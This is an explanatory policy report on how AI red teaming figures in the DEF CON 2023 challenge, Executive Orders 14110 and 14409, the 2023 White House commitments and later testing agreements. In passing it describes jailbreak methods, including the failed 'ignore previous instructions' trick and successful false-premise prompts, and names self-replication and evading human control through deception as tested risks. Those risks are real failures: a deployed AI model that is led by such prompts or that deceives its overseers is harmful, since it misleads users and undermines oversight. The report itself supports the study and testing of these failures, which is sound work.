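# AI red teaming in government policy, executive orders and voluntary commitments

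## What AI red teaming means in policy documents

AI red teaming is structured testing that looks for flaws in an AI system, usually by acting as an adversary would. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime, or try to steal the files that make the chatbot work. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written red teaming into voluntary pledges, two US executive orders and the European Union's AI Act, which uses the related term "adversarial testing". The documents differ on what counts as red teaming, which matters to companies that have promised or are required to do it.

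The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. A modern cyber red team may send phishing emails, exploit software bugs or test the locks on a building to learn whether a real intruder would get in.

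Language models gave "red teaming" a second meaning. A chatbot can do harm by producing hateful text or false advice, even if nobody has broken into a system. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how red teams came to provoke such answers on purpose, before users did. Anthropic, for example, told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly".

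Policy texts on red teaming also use other technical terms. A model evaluation is any systematic test of what a model can or will do, adversarial or not. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, that stop a model from giving harmful help. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws use it as a rough indicator of the model's capability.

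### The public test at DEF CON

The first large exercise with government backing took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced it in May, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped design the challenges, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), whose author worked at the office at the time. Three outside groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran the event. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers whose models were tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

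Participants worked through 21 challenges, each tied to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One asked them to extract a hidden credit card number. Others asked them to make the model invent a US law, deny being an AI, or get a sum wrong. When participants thought they had succeeded they submitted the conversation for grading. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions over two and a half days. Judges accepted 2,702 submissions, or about 42%. (The slides print 45.39%, which does not follow from their own counts.)

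Success depended heavily on the task. In The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024), the highest success rates are 76% for faulty arithmetic and 61% for invented geography. Only 20% of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations worked. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise worked far better. When one contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of ore. The evidence on role play is mixed. The Post reports that models mostly resisted familiar versions of it, while the organisers' own summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the successful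 strategies.

These rates cannot show whose model was safer, because the organisers did not label the data by developer and the entries differed: some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra layers of protection. Mislove wrote on 29 August 2023, while the analysis was still under way, that the event showed external red teaming (testing by people who do not work for the developer) could be effective at finding "novel AI risks". The published results support the more modest claim that a crowd can find many errors quickly, some of which, such as chatbots' poor arithmetic, were already known.

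### Three definitions and four test cases

A contest to make chatbots do bad arithmetic was mostly not red teaming in the cybersecurity sense, which requires an attacker. *What is Red Teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that leading AI developers had founded that July, summarises the cybersecurity usage as imitating "realistic attacks on systems" to find weak points and learn what likely adversaries can do and want. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, is similar. Majumdar and colleagues quote its security controls, under which a red team exercise should "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

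President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in 2025. Section 3(d) defines AI red teaming in two sentences. The first covers any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. This sentence doesn't require an adversary, so any organised search for flaws qualifies. The order defines "AI system" to include any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI.

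According to the second sentence of the order's definition, specialised teams "most often" do this work, using an adversary's methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. "Most often" describes usual practice and implies that some red teaming is done another way. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law read it this way soon after the order came out, calling AI red teaming an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of test. NIST's later glossary entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, keeps the order's first sentence but omits the second, so it doesn't mention adversarial methods at all.

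The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming for advanced models as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition also doesn't mention an adversary, but it covers only harm and threats to infrastructure, whereas the order covers flaws of every kind.

The differences are easier to see with concrete tests. Model weights, in the first row below, are the numerical parameters that determine what a model outputs, so anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

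| Test | Cybersecurity definition | Executive Order 14110 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in test on servers that store model weights | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Public prompt contest | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, if the outputs are harmful |
| Fixed benchmark with no adversary | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Experts measuring how far a model helps with a weapon | No | Yes | Yes |

The break-in test is the classic cyber exercise, and the Forum's "infrastructural threats" clearly cover it. Whether it counts as AI red teaming under the order depends on whether a storage server is part of a system that "operates" using AI. A server that only holds files may not be, and every example in the order's second sentence concerns a system's behavior or misuse rather than its theft.

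A prompt-hacking contest like the one at DEF CON easily meets the order's definition. Only parts of it fit the cybersecurity definition, such as the challenge in which contestants tried to gain administrator rights at a fictional company. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, reports that some experts consider prompt hacking closer to stress testing software than to cyber red teaming.

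Benchmarks are hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose a developer runs a thousand fixed questions through a model and counts the unsafe answers. This is a structured search for flaws, so it fits the first sentence of the order's definition, and nothing in the second sentence excludes it. It might also fit the Forum's wording, if running a fixed list counts as "probing". But the same brief describes measurement at scale as a later step that red teaming informs, so "probing" probably means something more exploratory.

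The cybersecurity definition leaves out the weapons case because nobody is attacking the system. The Forum covers it under "harmful capabilities", and counts Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts as an example. A model that accurately answers a question about a pathogen is, in one sense, working correctly, and only the mention of misuse in the order's second sentence makes clear that the order treats such an answer as a flaw. NIST's shortened entry therefore still covers the benchmark, but it makes the weapons test, arguably the one that governments care about most, harder to place.

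A broad definition of red teaming makes a duty to test easier to meet, because a company can run a benchmark, write up the failures and count the model as red-teamed. But it widens a duty to report test results, such as the one the order imposed for the most capable models, because more results have to be reported. CSET warned in 2023 that a testing requirement without an agreed definition would be "wide open for interpretation", and a company's lawyers would presumably choose the reading that made its particular duty easier to meet.

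Outside testers also worry about legal protection. US law gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith, including an exemption from the rules against circumventing copyright protection. Geiger and Chopra note that it is unclear whether this protection extends to a researcher who tricks a chatbot into a discriminatory answer, since bias is not strictly a security matter, even though the order would call both kinds of tester red teamers. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on the law around vulnerability research and security testing, addressed the terminology in comments that NIST dates to 2 February 2024. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reports that the Council stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing. The Council also told NIST that testing should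 be only one part of a programme that includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. It was still asking NIST to separate the categories of AI risk in its comments on the agency's later Cyber AI Profile.

### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that when companies and officials offer red teaming as an answer to every risk, it verges on security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They ask whether red teaming, as the executive order describes it, is concrete enough to build rules around ("the stuff of policy") or is "the stuff of vibes". They note that the order does not specify which risks red teaming should catch, who besides the developers should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, or whether red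 teaming is enough on its own.

Their evidence begins with six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. Some teams were chosen experts with months to work, some were crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some were language models attacking other language models. People short of time looked for failures that were easy to produce, so risks that took more effort to probe may have gone untested. The DEF CON slides show similarly uneven coverage, with 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card and 191 about overcorrection for bias. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and none disclosed its full cost. All six found problems, and no developer decided against releasing its model.

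That last fact is the kind of evidence most often quoted to show that red teaming is theater, but it is weaker than it looks, because a developer that finds a problem, fixes it and then releases the model has used red teaming properly. Outsiders could seldom tell whether this had happened because developers published so little about their fixes. Feffer and colleagues also found their cases by searching news stories and public reports, and four of the six appear in the Frontier Model Forum's own brief. Feffer and colleagues say they cannot see what companies do in private.

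The second body of evidence is Feffer and colleagues' survey of 104 research papers. Of these, 69 covered only what the survey terms dissentive risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 were limited to consentive risks, which people agree are harmful, such as leaks of private data. The methods ranged from writing prompts by hand to poisoning a model's training data, and Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have no agreed definition of red teaming. Some of this variety probably comes from how they selected the papers. Their search terms included "jailbreak", a word for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so the survey includes work that researchers may never have called red teaming.

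I think the public comments to NIST are better evidence than either, because the commenters had opposing interests and still agreed that the term was vague.

Google complained that people use "red teaming" as "a catch-all" for AI safety testing. Civil society groups and companies with long experience of red teaming both asked NIST for concrete guidance, but they disagreed about external testers. Google wanted external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety pressed for independent testers. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked that such testers get enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job.

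There is still a decent case for keeping the term broad, and Feffer and colleagues concede part of it. They call red teaming a valuable "big-tent idea", accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and report that in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The DEF CON results also support a broad definition, because false premises worked better than hacking tricks, and ordinary users often supply false premises unintentionally. A definition that required a hostile attacker would have excluded the exercise's most useful finding.

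Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order required NIST to write guidelines for red teaming within 270 days. The order's definition was therefore never meant to settle every question, and it is a little unfair to fault the order for those it leaves open. But this means the rule is only as good as the guidelines. A broad term does little harm in research, where researchers can explain in each paper what they did. When a legal duty relies on a broad term, the company being tested will supply the missing detail unless someone else does.

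Later critics have not agreed on a remedy. When CSET's researchers returned to DEF CON a year later, they found that the term "red teaming" had narrowed in practice. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing" and puts attacks on the surrounding software in a separate category. Majumdar and colleagues regard that narrowing as the real mistake, while *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes the opposite criticism. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and that a team that starts work once the model exists is too late to ask whether anyone should build it.

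That 2026 paper, on how researchers compare the success rates of attacks, limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking because the term "red teaming" is so broad. It also describes automated methods as blurring the line between red teaming and benchmarks.

A tighter definition would not solve every problem. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop of academics, officials and company staff, points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Yet people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a guarantee. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, likewise see reassuring the public, governments and investors as part of red teaming's purpose, and ask whose values decide what counts as harm. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes the charge of theater further, describing red teaming as a way for companies to show that they already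 have the danger under control. However, it relies on Feffer and colleagues for its evidence about how red teaming works, so it adds an interpretation more than an independent finding.

One practical response is to hold public red teaming exercises in which government takes a direct part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes this and reviews several early exercises, including a pilot by NIST. Another is to grade national policies, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) does on a scale that runs from no mention of red teaming, through encouragement without a definition, to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. Judged on its wording alone, Executive Order 14110 would fall somewhere in the middle, because it defined the term and ordered guidelines but named no method that a developer had to use.

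## Red teaming as a company promise: the 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would carry out AI red teaming, three months before Executive Order 14110 defined the term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight commitments appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which does not define red teaming or set a penalty for companies that fail to do it. The document calls the pledges "only a first step" towards binding rules.

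### What the companies promised

The first commitment is to red-team models or systems both internally and externally. For each major public release of a new model within scope, a company needs a detailed testing regime that draws on independent experts. The regime has to give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
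- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies also agreed to publish their red teaming procedures and the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. They agreed to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, either by setting up new bounties, contests or prizes or by including AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. They committed to creating or joining a forum to develop shared safety standards, including standards for red teaming.

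A company could keep these promises while doing very little. The text doesn't define "independent expert," so a developer may pick and pay its own testers. It also sets no minimum for the testers' time or access and specifies no result that would stop a release. If testers found that a model gave real help with a chemical weapon, the company could publish a summary and still release the model, even though the document opens by stating that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe first. No one is assigned to check whether companies keep the commitments. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's commentary, noted the lack of detail about the tests and the testers, and added that the companies would red-team their models before release in any case.

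### Which models the promise covered

The July commitments apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which they illustrate with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI accepted a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which compares a new model with the same company's most advanced model to date. Apple joined in July 2024.

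Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power. The industry's best model scores 90, and a company whose best model scores 80 is about to release a new model.

| New model's score | July wording (must beat 90) | September wording (must beat 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 85 | Not covered | Covered |
| 92 | Covered | Covered |

Under the July wording, a company that is still catching up can release its most capable model yet without having to red-team it. The September wording requires red teaming in this case. The two rules are identical for the company that already holds the industry record.

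The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous, since it could mean July 2023 or the day a new model is released. A model that beats the best of July 2023 but not the best at its release is covered only under the first reading. Neither text specifies how to measure overall power. Neither would cover a model that is mediocre in general but better at hacking than anything on the market, or a model that a company uses internally and never releases.

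The September text covers more models but requires less of each test, because companies must attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company like Adobe, because an image generator is unlikely to copy itself, but it lets the company decide what is relevant. The September text does not say that the first seven companies had accepted the new scope.

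### How the Frontier Model Forum filled in the practice

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the kind of body that companies pledged to create or join in the White House commitments. In October 2023, the Forum published a brief describing four red-teaming exercises by its members.

Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and assembled more than 20 in-house specialists in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields to probe the model before the company added any safeguards of its own. It also gave a small group of national security experts access to the model and interviewed them. Later, more than 50 of the company's specialists tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, with safeguards in place. They worked in weekly sprints and passed their findings to the teams responsible for measuring and fixing problems. They started with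 a list of risks from the first round and found new ones.

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and industry professionals, with expertise ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to fairness and law, and let them try early versions of GPT-4 and its safeguards. It summarized the results in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. According to the brief, some risks remained and the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

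Google DeepMind automated red teaming by having one language model write questions, a chatbot version of its Gopher model answer them, and an automatic scorer pick out the harmful answers. These methods produced about 500,000 questions, which provoked offensive replies at least as well as the human-written attacks from earlier research.

Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 working with biosecurity experts. It taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them a private interface without the monitoring applied to public use. The models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, and Anthropic warned that without safeguards the risks might become real within two or three years. It described red teaming at the time as "more art than science."

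These cases show what the July promise might mean in practice, such as recruiting 41 independent experts or spending 150 hours examining one risk closely. But only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly relied on outsiders for most of the work. None of the four accounts mentions self-replication or names a finding that would have blocked a release. Microsoft and OpenAI began their exercises in 2022, so the pledge cannot have prompted them.

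The Frontier Model Forum later gave red teaming a narrower role. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists red teaming alongside benchmarks and controlled trials. Benchmarks produce scores that developers can compare across models. Red teaming usually simulates a particular attacker and is good at finding unexpected risks. Controlled trials study people. In the taxonomy's example, one group gets a frontier model and another gets only web search, both attempt steps in making a pathogen, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

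The same brief separates tests of a model's maximum capability, before developers add safeguards, from tests of the safeguards. Microsoft did both, first on raw GPT-4 and then on Bing Chat. The White House text doesn't require both, so a company could test only its finished product. It might then learn that the model refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed the refusals.

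The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to test ordinary use as well as attacks. It suggests publishing only some test questions, because publishing all of them could help malicious users and the questions might leak into the training data of later models. This advice is reasonable, but a company that would prefer to publish less can also use it as a justification.

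### Whether the companies kept the promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The average score was 52%, which Wang and colleagues later corrected to 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Four of the indicators bear directly on red teaming:

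| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red teaming | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red teaming of all the listed risk areas | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Published results of adversarial testing | 5 | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

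The table follows the paper's summary chart. A separate table lists 19 internal and two external exercises for Salesforce, which would raise the first two counts to 8 and 9.

The audit's marking is much stricter for internal red teaming than for external red teaming. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection all described some internal testing but scored zero because they did not show that it covered the right kinds of risk. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their marks for external red teaming solely by taking part in the DEF CON contest of August 2023, although the pledge was to use outside experts for every major release. The contest cannot have tested the flagship models on which Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI were judged, because those models came out in 2024. Excluding these four companies, the audit has evidence of external red teaming at only four signatories, or five with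 Salesforce.

Google lost the mark for covering the risk areas because it left out tool use, Microsoft because it left out self-replication, and Amazon and Meta because they left out both. The audit applied the full list to every company, although the September signatories had promised to cover only the relevant areas. Anthropic's mark looks lenient by comparison, since the entry justifying it mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication.

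The audit's main limitation is that it gives a company no points when it finds no public evidence that the company kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so, and that the companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. That commitment covers the results of adversarial testing, so the last row of the table is the best evidence of broken promises. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described their testing but left out the results. A company could still reply that its model was out of scope. For example, the audit judged Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that the July wording probably did not cover.

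The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the marks, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on about half.

The audit also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024, averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten companies. This gap does not show that the Forum changed its members' behavior, because they include the largest developers, which had been red teaming before it existed, and because membership itself earned a company two of the 30 marks, or almost seven percentage points.

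Bounties for outside finders averaged only 34%, partly because of the scoring. The July text lets a company either start a new bounty or extend an old one, but the audit gives one mark for each. Google and Meta extended existing programmes and got half marks for doing what they had promised. The more serious complaint is about what the programmes exclude. A year after the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important safety problems such as jailbreaks. It also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both marks. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which predates the article, so a later change of policy does not explain the disagreement.

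Transformer's sources were also unimpressed by the companies' disclosure. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said outsiders don't know exactly what the companies test for in their red teaming or what the results are.

Some companies have since given more detail. On a voluntary commitments page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit METR among its outside testers. It also says it publishes red teaming results with each new model family and a report on the models' risks every three to six months. These are the company's own claims, and the page's description of external testing doesn't specify a minimum time for the testers or a result that would stop a release.

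### The Seoul commitments and the status of the 2023 pledges

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledges, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Wang and colleagues summarise the aims as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency for outsiders. According to Transformer, the companies promised to write policies that set thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk. This improves on the 2023 text, which has no such promise, but each company can later change the policy it wrote. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that Anthropic has dropped its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. It finds no robust commitment at Anthropic, OpenAI or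 Google DeepMind against releasing models they themselves judge highly dangerous.

The companies that made the 2023 pledges said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not undo the pledges, as Wang and colleagues note. It is harder to establish whether the companies still feel bound by them. In late 2024, after Trump's election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories about the pledges for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep their commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building responsible AI, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

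People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (March 2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House pledges from its site, and that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. On the July 2026 page, Anthropic links its red teaming to the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and two other industry pledges, but not to the White House ones.

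The pledges therefore still exist on paper, but there are few signs that anyone uses them as a standard. They may even have expired, because the EU and California now regulate some of the same issues. Anthropic cites California's law, SB 53, as a reason for its compliance framework. But the 2023 text doesn't specify whose regulations would end the pledges, how much those regulations must cover, or who decides.

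## Red teaming as information for the US government: the executive orders of 2023 and 2026

The companies that signed the 2023 pledges largely controlled what outsiders learned about their tests. Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most capable models to send their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their models so that agencies can test them. Neither order requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

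### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the White House's 2023 order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write red teaming guidelines. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), the Secretary of Commerce had only 90 days to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report their red-team results, so reporting was due to begin about six months before the guidelines were due.

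The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that would be dangerous without safeguards still meets the definition if its developer adds them.

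Nobody can confidently apply that definition before testing the model, so the order set interim thresholds based on training compute. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower presumably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

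Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs more slowly. The rule would have shown officials who could train a reportable model before anyone had done so. Developers also had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft.

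### A duty to report without a duty to test

Until NIST's guidance existed, a developer had to send the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four topics:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
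- self-replication or propagation

The list resembles the risk areas in the July 2023 pledges but omits societal risks such as bias. The order's definition of AI red teaming covers discriminatory outputs, but developers did not have to report tests for them during the interim period.

The word "any" also means that a company must report the tests it has run but doesn't have to run them. Suppose three companies each train a model above the threshold. The first tests it for biological risks and finds that it gives real help with a weapon. The second tests only for bias, and the third tests nothing. All three comply with the order, though only the first has a result it must report.

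This gave companies a reason not to red-team their models, though probably a weak one. The second and third companies would still have had to report their training and security measures, and an official would almost certainly have noticed that the red-team results were missing. Most companies capable of training such a model had also promised to red-team it.

The wording is less clear for the period after NIST's guidance, when developers would have had to report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance" from NIST. This seems to imply that a test had taken place, and Commerce might have read it as requiring one, but the order never directly required companies to run one.

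The reporting section gave officials no power to stop a release. A company could have shared internal results with Commerce showing that its model helped novices make a pathogen, and then released the model the next day.

The usual reply is that the government needed information before it could write sensible rules, and the 2023 order gives this some support. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report to the president on which kinds of model might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The report also had to recommend how to regulate or oversee those models, including through requirements for safety evaluations.

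The president also had limited legal power to require more than reporting. Just Security, discussing the 2026 order, notes that a president cannot lawfully create a permit system for AI models without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal can be a crime. A duty to report was therefore much easier to impose by executive order than a duty to seek approval. But the case for gathering information first depends on somebody later using it, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months.

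### What the government did before the revocation

In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to submit reports, including safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. In September it proposed a permanent rule under which companies above the thresholds would report every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

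In July 2024, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI. The guide describes red teams of ordinary users, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI, and leaves the choice to the developer. That month the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, also issued draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It revised them in January 2025, but they were still a draft when the 2023 order was revoked. NIST had therefore produced a good deal of advice on red teaming, but no finished standard that Commerce could use to judge a company's results.

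The order did not require Commerce to publish what it received, so outsiders cannot tell how many red-team results arrived or whether any changed an official decision.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The voluntary parts of the system fared better than the compulsory one. NIST kept its published guidance, and the AI Safety Institute kept the testing agreements it had announced with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Those agreements could continue without the order because they depended on the companies' consent.

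### The government's testing centre since 2025

The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that he said "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", but indicated that the centre would not abandon safety concerns. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

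The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by the centre, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

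This is a larger testing programme than any the 2023 order is known to have produced, and it is voluntary. But the number 40 does not show what effect the tests had. NIST's announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, and it identifies no case in which a developer delayed or changed a release because of a test.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey that order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's current duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security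 risks. The centre is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Control of the centre may be moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would instead require Commerce to maintain an AI centre at NIST, making it harder for an administration to close or move it.

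NIST is also still working out how to test models, more than two years after the 2023 order's deadline for red teaming guidelines. It has announced that it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, never uses the term "red teaming". Section 3 sets up a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for early access to models. The process would run roughly as follows:

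1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the test and a threshold, in consultation with other offices.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
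5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The trusted partners get early access so that they can improve security, especially for critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding holes in software helps both attackers and defenders, so a utility that gets it early has a chance to repair its systems before criminals can use it.

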